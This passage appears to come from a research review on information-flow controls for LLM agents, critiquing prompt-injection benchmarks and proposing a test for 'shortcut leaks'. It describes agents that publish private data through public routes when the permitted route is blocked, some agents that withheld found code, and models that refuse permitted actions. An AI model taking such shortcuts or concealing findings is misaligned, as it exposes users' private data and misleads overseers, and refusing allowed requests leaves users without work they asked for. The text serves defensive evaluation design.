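Some flow-control systems have come closer. Shim and colleagues drew some of FlowSeal's test cases from PrivacyLens, but in their version the recipient tries to extract the data. The RTBAS tasks without an attacker and APPA's office scenarios are closer to ordinary work. APPA's result is the most relevant to shortcuts, because APPA had no breaches even with the prompt that encouraged them, and it always applied its readers check unless an authority approved an exception. But the study doesn't compare a strict readers check with the exception for trusted contexts.

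### What a zero attack rate leaves out

FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo, and Flowsh stopped all 19 of its attack cases. Both tests used policies with the exception for trusted contexts. A planted attack begins when the agent reads untrusted text, so the exception no longer applies by the time the agent tries to send data. The tests therefore provide little evidence about shortcuts like PixelLeak, which the exception would let through.

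Suppose an agent working only with trusted data tries to publish something private in 5% of its tasks. With the exception in place, all of those attempts succeed, but the measured attack rate is still zero, as it would be if the agent tried in half of its tasks.

Many of the designs rest on the same assumption. Stanley and colleagues observe that earlier flow-control work "assumes the LLM executes correctly unless exposed to untrusted data". For ordinary tasks, *Flowsh* reports completions and approvals, not leaks.

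### A test for shortcut leaks

There appears to be no published study that blocks an agent's usual route, leaves an easy public one open, and compares release policies using correct labels. Caldwell and colleagues say the natural next step for ScopeBench is to add tasks with both a permitted route and a forbidden shortcut, and that the benchmark could be used to compare control systems as well as models.

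Such a test could use three versions of one task. In each, Ann asks her agent to show reviewers a screenshot, and the agent reads only trusted data.

| Version | Can the agent attach images? | Who may see the screenshot? | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route open | Yes | The reviewers | Attach it to the pull request |
| Route blocked | No | The reviewers | Save it and ask Ann to add it |
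| Public picture | No | Everyone | Upload it to a public repository |

Comparing the first two versions would show whether the missing feature causes the leak. The third would penalise a system that refuses every public upload. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) use similar pairs, in which an agent must carry out a request in one half and refuse it in the other. Even when their software blocked every unauthorised call, ten models passed only 63% of the pairs on average, because they often failed to do what they were allowed to do. Similarly, a check that stops the public upload can't make the agent save the picture for Ann.

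The researchers would set the labels and each destination's readers by hand, so that labelling mistakes would not affect the comparison. They would run the same tasks under five policies: no check, a trust check, a readers check with an exception for trusted contexts, a readers check with that exception limited to colleagues, and a readers check that always applies. The agent would need a shell as well as ordinary tools, since the PixelLeak uploads went through the command line.

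Four counts matter:

- **Attempts:** how often the agent tries to send data to someone its label excludes. If it never tries, a policy with no leaks has proved nothing.
- **Leaks:** how often an excluded person could open the data. The test should check this after every call, because an agent might upload a picture and delete it later, much as some agents in ScopeBench found the code and withheld it.
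- **Completions:** how often the agent reaches an acceptable result, counted separately for each version.
- **Approvals:** how many questions the user gets, including those in tasks that fail.

If the labels are correct, the strict readers check should allow no leaks, so any leak would point to a route that the system failed to monitor. It is harder to predict how often the exception lets data out. It is also harder to predict how many fewer tasks the agent would complete, and how many more approvals it would need, if the exception were removed.

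The test would also need many different tasks. If none of n independent tasks leaks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true leak rate is about 3/n. That limit is roughly 15% for 19 tasks, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tasks.
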